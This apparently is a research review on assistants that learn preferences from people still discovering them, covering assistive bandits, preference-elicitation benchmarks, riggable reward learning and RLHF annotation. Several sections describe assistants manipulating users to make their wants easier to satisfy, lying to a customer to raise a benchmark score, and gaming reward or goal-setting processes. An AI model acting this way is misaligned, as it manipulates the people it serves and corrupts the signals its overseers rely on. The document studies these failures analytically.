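Even a program that obeys every shutdown order has to find out what a person wants, often by watching what she chooses. Suppose Mara has booked eight weekends in a row in village A and has never been to village B. Her sister wants to know which village would suit Mara better.

If the sister assumes that Mara already knows her values, she can use the logistic choice model, with β = 1 and A either better than B by 1 or worse by 1. Each booking multiplies the odds that A is better by about 2.7. Eight bookings multiply them by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the sister ends up 99.97% sure that A is better.

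Now suppose the sister assumes that Mara is still learning. The values of the two villages to Mara are drawn independently from the N(0, 1) bell curve, she learns a village's value in one weekend, and she always goes where she expects more. Her first booking is a toss-up. After a weekend in A, she books it again only if it turned out to be worth more than zero, which is what she expects of B. So the sister learns from the second booking that A is better than average, and her probability that A beats B rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The other six bookings add nothing, because Mara would have made them anyway. If each weekend gave Mara only a noisy impression of a village's value, the sister would learn a little more about A from the later bookings, but her belief about B would still be exactly what it was at the start.

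*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) models a customer who is still learning her preferences, and whose estimate of an item improves only after she has tried similar items. The usual recommendation models assume that the noise in her answers stays constant over time. Recent research on assistants, such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), still assumes that the person already knows what she wants.

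### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues wanted a model of helping someone who doesn't yet know what she likes. They started from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among N options, each of which pays a random reward from its own fixed distribution. She has to divide her time between trying options she knows little about and returning to the one that has done best. Her regret after T rounds is how much she has lost by not always choosing the best option:

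regret = Σ (μ* − μ of the option chosen)

Here μ is an option's average reward, μ* is the highest average, and the sum runs over the T rounds.

The assistive bandit adds a robot between the player and the machines. If Mara is the player and a booking program is the robot, each round goes as follows:

1. Mara asks for a village, based on where she has been and how each visit felt.
2. The program sees her request and books a village, which may be a different one. It remembers all her earlier requests and its own bookings.
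3. Mara goes and finds out how the weekend feels. The program never does.

The program's goal is to maximize Mara's total reward, though it never observes that reward. It decides where she goes, so it can influence what she learns.

### Who can be helped?

Someone who already knows her values is easy to help. Suppose Mara asks for the best village with a fixed probability f* and for each other village i with a smaller probability fᵢ. The program can simply book whichever village she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret, added up over any number of rounds, is then at most

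Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the worse villages. The proof uses the fact that the probability of a worse village leading the count shrinks exponentially with the number of requests, so the expected mistakes add up to a finite number. With two villages that differ by 1, and Mara asking for the better one 73% of the time, the limit is about 8.8, whether she travels for one year or fifty.

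Helping a learner is at least as hard as playing the bandit oneself, because the program gets its information about the rewards second-hand. Even a player who sees every reward can't avoid total regret growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Chan and colleagues therefore begin with the weaker goal of making the average regret per round fall towards zero.

The program can achieve this if Mara most often asks for the village with the best average so far. To make up for her reluctance to explore, it reserves some rounds for sending her to each village in turn, and makes these rounds steadily rarer. It could use rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which are only 100 of the first 10,000. In all other rounds it books her most frequent request, which smooths out her occasional odd ones. Because Mara keeps returning to every village, her averages approach the true values, and the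 best village eventually becomes her most frequent request.

Without those reserved rounds, copying her most frequent request can lock in the wrong option. Suppose a weekend in the city is always worth 0.5 to Mara, while a weekend in the village is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. She tries the village first and has a bad weekend, which happens 30% of the time. The village's average is now 0, so she asks for the city. She has requested each place once, and if the program breaks the tie in favour of her latest request, it books the city. She learns nothing about the village there, so she keeps asking for the city and the program keeps booking it. From then on, she gets an average of 0.2 less each weekend than she would in the village. Chan and colleagues' proof has the same structure, with one option of known value and one unknown.

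Mara would have made this mistake without the program. But the rule that works so well for someone who knows her values didn't correct it, whereas a program with reserved rounds would have sent her back to the village.

The oddest result concerns a person who stays after a win and switches after a loss. If every weekend is either good or bad, she asks for the same village after a good one and a randomly chosen different village after a bad one. She does badly alone, because if village A is good 80% of the time and B 40%, she spends a quarter of her weekends in B, however long she continues. But the program can infer from each request whether the previous weekend was good. It therefore has all the information she has, and can follow the best strategy available to someone who sees the rewards.

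This works only if the program treats her request as a report on last weekend and largely ignores it as a request. Chan and colleagues point out that she needn't even try to choose well. She could ask for the first village on the list after a bad weekend and the second after a good one, no matter which village she had visited.

### How much must her choices reveal?

In general, a learner is easier to help if her choices contain more information about which option is best. Suppose each of N options is equally likely to be the best, and the program books a worse one with probability at most f. Her choices up to that point must then have provided at least

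(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about the best option. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess correctly from a given amount of information. To be wrong at most 10% of the time with 16 villages, the program needs at least 2.6 bits. With two villages the formula never rises above zero, so it sets no requirement.

The same number of bits has to pass from Mara's experiences to her choices. She can't reveal what she hasn't learned, so the program has to let her sample each option often enough. Chan and colleagues conclude that a program that always books its current best guess can't match the logarithmic regret of a good player.

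Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, derive a limit for each option separately. They consider an observer who only watches a learner's choices, without influencing them or seeing her rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Whatever method the observer uses, there are cases in which his average error about an option's value is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

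where n is the expected number of times she tries it. To halve this floor, she has to try the option four times as often. If she never tries it, as Mara never tried village B, the floor doesn't fall at all.

But Guo and colleagues found that a learner can reveal more than an expert. If Mara knew that A was best, she would go there every weekend, and her sister would learn only that B was worse. If Mara is still learning, she may go back to B several times before giving up on it, and she will usually give up sooner if B is much worse. An observer who knows which learning rule she follows can use this pattern to estimate how much worse each option is, at least for two common families of rules. The errors in these estimates shrink about as fast as the limit allows.

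However, her rule has to respond to what she feels. If she visits every village a fixed number of times and then settles on one, her sister can see which village she picked but can't estimate how far behind the others were. Good learners also soon stop visiting bad villages, which leaves her sister with little evidence about them. If the number of visits to a bad village grows only with the logarithm of the number of weekends, going from 100 weekends to 10,000 reduces the lower bound on her sister's error by just 29%.

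Recommendation systems have a similar problem. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the system observes only whether a user accepts an item, and only the user learns how much she enjoyed it. The paper finds an unavoidable gap in performance between this system and one that observes her enjoyment directly.

### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested their ideas on simulated people, who played 50 rounds with four options. Each option paid 1 or 0, and its chance of paying 1 was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robot was a neural network that the researchers trained on many simulated games, separately for each type of person.

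There were five types of learner. One chose the best-looking option 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random. Another used the win-stay, lose-shift rule. A third used Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. A fourth used the upper credible limit rule, which psychologists have used to model people. It favours options that look good or remain uncertain, with some noise. The fifth used the Gittins index, which is close to the best possible strategy.

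The researchers first looked at what an observer would infer from just five choices. They scored the inference by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true rewards, so an observer who ignored the choices would score 0. An observer who modelled the learning correctly scored between 0.02 and 0.95, depending on the type of learner. One who assumed that the person already knew her values scored between −0.30 and 0.20. For three of the five types, this observer scored below 0, which is worse than ignoring the choices.

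The robot then helped each type of learner over 100,000 games. When it had trained on the right type, it significantly reduced the regret of every learner except the Gittins learner, who had little room to improve. With the robot's help, the win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, almost as low as the Gittins learner's unassisted 3.2. Across 12 variants of the learning rules, learners whose first five choices revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). Less random learners also tended to be easier to help.

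The table shows how much total reward the robot added or lost under different assumptions about the person.

| Actual person | Right type assumed | Assumed mostly greedy | Assumed Gittins | Assumed to know her values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
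| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows her values | 1.46 | 0.24 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

A robot that assumed the learner already knew her values made her worse off in four cases out of five, but assuming the wrong kind of learning could be just as harmful. The mostly greedy learner benefited only from a robot trained on her own type. That robot gave at least some help to all four of the weaker learners, though, so it might be a reasonable default when nobody knows how a person learns. The loss for the Gittins player comes from imperfect training, since a robot that copied her would have lost nothing.

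In another version, the robot moved first and either chose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to first try the options on her behalf, then watch what she picked, and finally stick with the option it estimated was best. A robot that assumed she already knew her values skipped the first stage because it had no reason to show her anything. Win-stay, lose-shift was also less useful in this version because all the person's choices took effect, including those she made only to communicate.

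### Has anyone tried this with people?

Chan and colleagues name the lack of real people as a major limitation, and the nearest studies with people each change something important.

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 rounds with suggestions from several programs. The programs saw the rewards, so they didn't have to infer anything from people's choices, and the players always made the final choice. Two of the programs did almost equally well alone, with regrets of 22 and 23, but people paired with the better one had a regret about 6 lower than people paired with the other. This supports the claim that being good at a task is different from being good at helping someone learn it. People switched to a program's suggestion only about once in 30 rounds, though the suggestions affected their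 later choices. Chan and colleagues' simulated people, by contrast, accept whatever the robot does. Someone who asked for one village and kept arriving in another might start asking differently, or stop using the program.

In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021), the program did have to learn partly from a person's choices. A person and a program each chose half of a joint action, like two cooks stacking a burger, and the program saw only some of the rewards. It predicted what its better-informed partner would do and chose its own half accordingly. The user studies suggest that people prefer this program to the alternatives as a partner. This is the closest test, but the program still saw some rewards, and the participants were learning which actions produced rewards rather than what they enjoyed.

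Tian and Tomizuka (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tested the idea that a robot can model how someone learns and steer that learning. Their robotic arm taught people to control it better remotely. These people were learning how the arm moved, and their goals weren't in doubt.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), a more direct successor, also used simulated people. It modelled a learner who was too cautious and gave the robot an exact description of her bias and the category of each reward. When the risky option was better, the robot's help raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased learner, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, her caution had already been helping her, and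 the robot's help lowered her return from 161.4 to 159.2.

The theorems show that an assistant could help someone discover her preferences by watching her choices. The method has not been tested with real people, and the simulations suggest that how well it works depends on how closely the assistant's model matches the way a person learns.

### Recovering what she currently believes

An observer might settle for learning what Mara thinks of each village now, since that is what drives her choices. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, show how to do this for learners who choose at random but favour options that seem likely to be the best. In one version of their model, the probability of choosing option a is

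q_a = Φ((μ_a − κ) / σ_a)

where μ_a is now her current estimate of the option, σ_a is how uncertain she is about it, Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If the observer knows q, he can undo the formula. With z_a for the value at which Φ equals q_a, the difference between her estimates is

μ_A − μ_B = σ_A × z_A − σ_B × z_B

He can calculate each σ without seeing any rewards, because it depends only on her prior, the noise and how often she has tried the option.

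With Mara's N(0, 1) prior and weekend noise with a standard deviation of 2, σ is 0.71 for A and 1 for B after four visits to A and none to B. If she picks A 70% of the time, she must currently think that A is better by 0.90. At 71% the difference is 0.94, so a small error in the probability barely changes the result. But at 99% the difference is 4.0, and at 99.9% it is 5.3. Once she has nearly settled on A, the observer can no longer tell how strongly she prefers it. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which she is still exploring.

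The observer also has to know the probabilities, and a single choice doesn't reveal them. In one experiment, the simulated learner kept her probabilities fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, and the observer counted how often she picked each option. People choosing weekend trips would reconsider before making 500 choices. Petriconi and colleagues suggest that the observer could use less data by taking into account that beliefs change gradually. The method still recovers only what Mara believes about B, which may be wrong if she has never been there.

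### Beliefs, temptations and preferences together

If a person's choices depend on her beliefs as well as her values, the observer can try to infer both. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for someone walking around a small map looking for a place to eat. The observer considers every combination of what she likes, what she believes about which restaurants are open, whether and how she is time-inconsistent, how strongly she discounts the future, and how random her actions are. He starts with a uniform prior on each and updates it after seeing her route.

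The time-inconsistent walkers use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 now. A naive walker doesn't foresee that she will change her mind like this. She takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. A sophisticated walker expects to give in and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

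In one example, the walker eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. Counting meals suggests that she prefers doughnuts. The model puts the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, because temptation would explain both the doughnuts and the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also judged that she prefers the café. The paper treats this as a match, but the margin of error for the 54% includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people make the same inferences as the model.

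If the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may also have taken the detour because she believed it was open and wanted to eat there. The more confident the observer is that she believed this, the more confident he should be that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is not evidence of whether she likes noodles.

These inferences rest on a list of possible errors. The observer can find a false belief about a noodle shop or a weakness for doughnuts because the model includes both, but would attribute any other systematic error to one of these or to noise. (Separating values from mistakes without such assumptions is a harder problem.) The walker also knows what every meal is worth to her. An observer could in principle treat Mara's opinion of village B like the walker's belief about the noodle shop, as something she might have wrong, but he would also need a model of how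 her opinion changes after each visit, which the assistive bandit provides.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs when a person compares two unfinished sequences of events. A chess player may prefer the game in which she captures the queen, but only because she expects to win from there. They score each sequence by

the rewards so far + V(final state)

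where V is what she expects to follow. A learner that estimates both parts can recover her goals even if her expectations are wrong. A learner that assumes her expectations are correct may conclude that she values capturing queens. The proof requires that a reward function describes her preferences and that, in the future she imagines, where a sequence ends has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. It also assumes that she has settled goals to recover.

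### Choices made under uncertainty

Uncertainty about the world can make a person's values easier to infer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study someone who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and may be wrong in either direction, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat each patient for a heart attack.

Suppose Mara decides every Friday whether to go walking the next day. Her loss is c if she walks on a wet day and 1 − c if she misses a dry one. If the chance of a dry day is q, her expected loss is (1 − q) × c if she goes and q × (1 − c) if she stays at home. Going minimizes her expected loss whenever q is at least c.

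If Mara goes when the chance of a dry day is 40% but stays in when it is 30%, her sister can conclude that c is between 0.3 and 0.4. A wet walk is then between 0.43 and 0.67 times as bad for Mara as a missed dry day. If the forecast were always certain, Mara would go on every dry day and stay in on every wet one, whatever the value of c, so her sister could never learn from these choices how Mara weighs the two mistakes.

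To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how often cases close to Mara's threshold come up. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If forecasts near her threshold are ten times rarer, the sister needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do much better.

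The method still works for some people who decide badly. For example, a doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, he needs to see no more decisions than before. If he has to find out which measurements she uses, the number of decisions he needs grows with 1/ε², and he needs a further technical assumption.

The result has three main conditions. The observer must know the true probability in each case, the person must minimise her expected cost, and enough cases must fall near her threshold. If Mara thinks the forecasters are too gloomy, her sister will put Mara's threshold in the wrong place. People also often depart from expected-utility theory, as Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge.

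They also take c as fixed and, in effect, known to the person deciding. If Mara doesn't yet know how much a wet walk bothers her, she should act on her average estimate of c, and her decisions would reveal that estimate. After she gets soaked a few times, it might rise from 0.35 in spring to 0.5 in autumn, and no single threshold would fit her decisions in both seasons.

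## How can an assistant help when a person cannot yet say what they want?

Mara may not know how much a wet walk bothers her until she has come home soaked a few times, and an observer who only watches her decisions has to wait until then to find out. An assistant that talks to her can help her form some of her preferences before she signs a lease, by asking questions, showing her examples and explaining things she has never heard of.

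### Questions, examples and explanations

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models this kind of help with COPREF, short for "co-constructed preferences". In its example, a woman buying hiking boots can give her size and budget, but doesn't know that boots come in different widths or that tread depth affects where she can safely walk. Asking her what tread depth she wants doesn't help until she learns why it matters.

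In the model, the person has a target item x*, and items differ on a set of features F. On each feature, her preferred value is whatever value the target has. At turn t of the conversation, however, she has formed preferences over only some of the features:

S_t ⊆ F

At the end, she judges the assistant's recommendations only by the features in S_t. Most earlier systems assume that S_t = F from the start. For example, a method that picks questions by information gain usually assumes that she can answer any question it picks.

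COPREF sorts features by what a person needs in order to form a preference, using a scheme from the economics of consumer information:

- **Search features** need only a question. Mara can say what rent she would pay as soon as someone asks.
- **Experience features** need an example. She may have no view on low ceilings until she sees some.
- **Credence features** need an explanation. She can't say whether she would accept a septic tank if she doesn't know that she would have to pay someone to empty it.

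Examples and explanations can also bring out search features, but a question alone never brings out the other two types. A feature's type can differ from person to person. A plumber, for example, would need no help with the septic tank.

Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

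The requests for help are better evidence than the 85% and 75% figures. They show that people often admit they can't answer when a form lets them. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, without checking whether it lasted or survived a change of wording, so some answers may have been non-attitudes. They also never repeated a question without giving help, so the study can't show how many people would have answered the second time anyway. The participants were mostly young, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

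### Can current assistants do it?

COSHOP, a benchmark by the same researchers, tests AI agents on simulated shoppers who follow the COPREF model. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 shoppers and a catalogue of about 27,000 to 39,000 items for each. Each shopper's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the target, so it has to find the item and teach her enough to recognise it.

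Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences in advance, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them by talking to her. The best result in any domain in these conversations was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes, and no agent did better than 20% on books. Part of the difficulty was that questions couldn't bring out some preferences. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions could bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some needed an example or an explanation.

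Even when the target was among the five recommendations, the shopper sometimes chose something else. Saracay and colleagues replayed her final choice and found two causes. One was that reports left out or misdescribed features of the items. Replacing them with complete descriptions helped some agents, especially gpt-oss-120b. For the remaining agents, most of the gap arose because the shopper still had too few preferences to distinguish the target from the alternatives. This lack of preferences also made the target harder to find. No agent brought out more than 54% of the shopper's preferences on average in any domain.

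The transcripts suggest why. The agents asked many questions and showed examples but almost never explained anything, so they brought out no credence features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something she had already said. Agents often described examples only by the features she had mentioned, which taught her nothing. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Both agents that were given access to the shopper's past purchases did worse in all three domains.

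Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their shoppers are easier to help than real people, because one suitable example or explanation is always enough and the shoppers never forget or revise a preference. Other parts of the design make the task harder. The researchers assigned features to types by comparing each person's past purchases with the catalogue, which made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers, though many readers can name an author they like without an explanation. The program that identified which features the agent had asked about was also right only 74% of the time. The low scores are therefore better evidence of what the agents did not do than of how often they would fail with real customers.

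### Preferences that appear or give way

A shopper may also have to give up a preference because nothing satisfies it. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on this and three other situations, with 100 scenarios in online shopping and 100 in travel booking. A language model plays the customer and follows strict rules about when to reveal each preference. The table gives an example of each situation and the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the agent fully satisfied the preference.

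| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated but firm | She gives her shoe size only if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated but flexible | She wants a king-size room but would be fairly happy without one | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | She wants an upgrade for under $150 but would accept $200 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | She wants carbon-fibre plates in her running shoes, but only once the agent mentions them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

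The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the agent gets some credit even when it fails. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in 26% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel ones. A second prompt required the agents to state before each action whether the customer's preferences were still unclear. This made little difference to the stronger models, but it made Llama 3.1 70B ask so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

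The paper calls triggered preferences the hardest kind in both domains, but its results support this only for shopping. In travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones. Each booking has only about 14 options, one of which satisfies every preference, so an agent can find that option from the customer's other preferences and satisfy a triggered preference it never brought up. The shopping score is imprecise because the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences.

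Both benchmarks fix the customer's preferences before the conversation begins. The agent affects which ones she notices and which she gives up, but unlike a real assistant, it can't change what she would have wanted. *ACCORD* gives full marks for satisfying the fallback when the original preference is unachievable, which is fair because nothing in the benchmark satisfies the original. Outside the benchmark, an assistant scored this way could raise its score by telling Mara, falsely, that no cottage in her price range has a garden.

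### Steering people towards easy wants

Suppose a letting program assigns equal probability to Mara being suited to the city and to the country. Good flats are plentiful and good cottages are scarce, so it scores 10 for housing someone who wants the city, 4 for housing someone who wants the country, and 0 for booking the wrong kind of home. If it asks her plainly, she will answer correctly, and its expected score is 7.

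The program could show her photographs of damp cottages before it asks. Someone suited to the city would still say "city", and someone suited to the country would now say "city" 80% of the time. The program would therefore hear "city" with probability 0.9. If its score depends on what she says she wants, it expects

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

so it shows her the photographs. If its score depends on which home really suits her, it expects

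0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4

and it does better to ask plainly. The photographs and her answers are the same in both cases. The difference is that in the first calculation her answer sets the program's target, while in the second it is evidence about a target that the program can't move.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction precise. A learning process is riggable if the learner can change, on average, which values it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if those values depend only on facts about the world, so the learner does something like ordinary Bayesian updating.

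One example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking her is the worse action for both a future banker and a future doctor.

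In a simulation of this example, the learner had to walk to a parent to ask. When it already knew that its mother would say "banker", it still went to her before collecting the money, because only hearing the answer would set its values. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. With its values still not set, it collected the money and gave itself a score of 4.9, but its true score was −0.1 by the values its mother would have given it.

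An assistant could steer its questioning toward a particular answer without lying. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, phrase the question ambiguously, or pick the hypothetical case most likely to produce that answer.

### Keeping the target out of reach

One safeguard is to require that no action change what the learner expects to conclude on average. Everitt and Hutter placed a similar constraint on an agent that could tamper with its own reward. The requirement rules out the photographs, but Armstrong and colleagues show that it isn't enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is supposed to be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. Its goal will still be a win for white half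 the time, so the average hasn't changed. But its goal is now for its opponent to win, which is much easier to arrange.

Armstrong had already proposed a stricter condition that closes this gap. The average must stay the same given any fact, such as the coin landing heads. A program that plays white after heads can't then swap its goal. For an assistant, the condition must cover every fact that might be linked to Mara's answer, including how easy each answer would be to satisfy.

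Another approach is to learn what Mara would have said if the assistant had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a goal written in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote an hour ago can't affect that goal. An agent told to pursue whatever is in the envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that goal by doing so. They prove that this last method makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

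The method suits a person who already has an answer much better than someone whose preferences are incomplete, because without the assistant, Mara would have had no view on septic tanks. The designers could specify a better default, such as a balanced explanation followed by a plain question, but then they would have to decide what counts as balanced. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to get these details right in advance.

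A third proposal, also Armstrong's, is to make the assistant indifferent to changes in its values. It pursues its old values until an approved change and its new ones afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. In Mara's case, the program could receive 6 extra points whenever she chose the country, so that either answer was worth 10. It would then have no reason to show her the photographs, but also no reason to ask her a good question. Armstrong suggests using such an agent as a starting point for one that also has a reason to learn.

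### Whose preferences count when they change?

These safeguards assume that there is a right answer for the assistant to leave alone. If Mara's preferences really change, someone also has to decide which of them the assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which the assistant's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next θ:

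T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health does this better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

The table summarises the eight objectives that they compare.

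| What the assistant maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by her preferences at that moment | It gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with everything, by her final preferences | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Satisfaction by her initial preferences | It can stop her changing her mind, or make her miserable later |
| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without it | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
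| Satisfaction at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without it | Often it can do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction with the next step only | It may offer clickbait, and it plans badly |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgment |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she might come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

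Using a person's initial preferences can be unsafe, even though the assistant then gets no credit for satisfying new ones. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and once he becomes a poet he hates it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

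Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't reliably help either. In another example, the assistant at first gets a reward of −100 for showing Bob conspiracy theories, because he dislikes them. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and after that the assistant gets 100 for each one. An assistant that plans only one step ahead doesn't show him any, while one that plans three steps ahead converts him. But the one-step planner would show people clickbait, which pleases them now and lowers their trust later. An assistant that plans further ahead would take the lost trust into account.

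Carroll and colleagues also prove that an assistant that maximises a person's satisfaction at each moment will eventually change her preferences permanently if the change would make her even slightly more rewarding to serve on average and the assistant plans far enough ahead. The proof covers only a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and no chance events.

The numbers alone don't show whether influence is bad. The same figures could describe a Bob who dreads exercise and comes to love it, and many people would want an assistant to help him make that change. In this model θ also includes beliefs, so explaining septic tanks to Mara counts as influence. A rule requiring her θ to develop as it would have without the assistant would therefore forbid most of what COPREF recommends. The last rule in the table is more permissive, because Mara might prefer the explanation to no help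 whichever view she ended up with. But it gives no guidance when her possible preferences conflict. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right for every case, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

Later work has widened the problem more than it has solved it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers regulate how a person's preferences develop over time. The changes should be coherent, well informed and free from manipulation. The person should endorse them on reflection, and they should leave her more able to act for herself. The paper notes that schools and public health campaigns already deliberately shape what people want. These standards would help a designer find obvious abuses, but they are harder to apply to Alice, who endorses her new eating habits, because people could disagree about whether her assistant manipulated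 or reassured her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) looks at whole populations, where it also matters how fast circumstances change, who is connected to whom and how much people differ.

### What the person can do

People can also try to steer the assistant themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models someone who decides deliberately whether to open a recommendation but decides on impulse how long to stay. The algorithm maximises the time she spends. One example is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her.

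Suppose the singer holds her attention for 20 minutes and calm music for 10. If she always accepts both, the algorithm will keep playing the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, she has to accept the singer less than half the time, so that the singer's average falls below 10 minutes. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the algorithm ends up steering everyone else. She may have to look quite far ahead, and how far depends partly on what other users do, because the algorithm uses their behaviour to guess what she wants.

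The listener doesn't need to look nearly as far ahead if she can send a small, tiresome signal, such as an extra click that brings no benefit. The click shows her dislike because a user who was happy with the singer wouldn't make the effort, and she can click without giving up the recommendation. However, the result is a theorem about ideal users and an ideal algorithm, and the listener already knows that calm music is better for her, while someone still finding out what she liked wouldn't know when to click.

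## What follows for training AI systems on limited human feedback?

Much of what a language model learns about people's wishes comes from paid annotators who compare pairs of its answers. An annotator may have to choose between two answers about a politician she has barely heard of, then move straight on to the next pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a training signal.

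### From choices to scores

The first step is to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It uses the logistic choice model, so the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Training looks for the scores that minimise

−Σ log P(winner beats loser)

over all the choices in the data. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores.

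Scores take the place of θ in this formula, so using it means assuming that annotators already know what they prefer and that noise explains any remaining variation in their choices. It also pools everyone's choices as if one person had made them. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions: each annotator has a preference, the task measures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but much less so when annotators judge whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. Few researchers have asked whether annotators' answers express preferences at all, though many have questioned how to combine them.

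### Torn, divided or too few

If 70% of annotators choose answer A over answer B, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, regardless of why the annotators disagree.

When a model predicts a 70% chance that someone will choose A over B, everyone may be torn, choosing A with probability 0.7, or 70% of people may be sure of A and the rest sure of B. The model may also have too little data. If seven of ten people chose A, a 95% interval for the true figure runs from about 35% to 93%. If 700 of 1,000 did, it runs from about 67% to 73%. But with one answer from each person, the developers still couldn't tell whether people were torn or divided, because both cases produce the same data.

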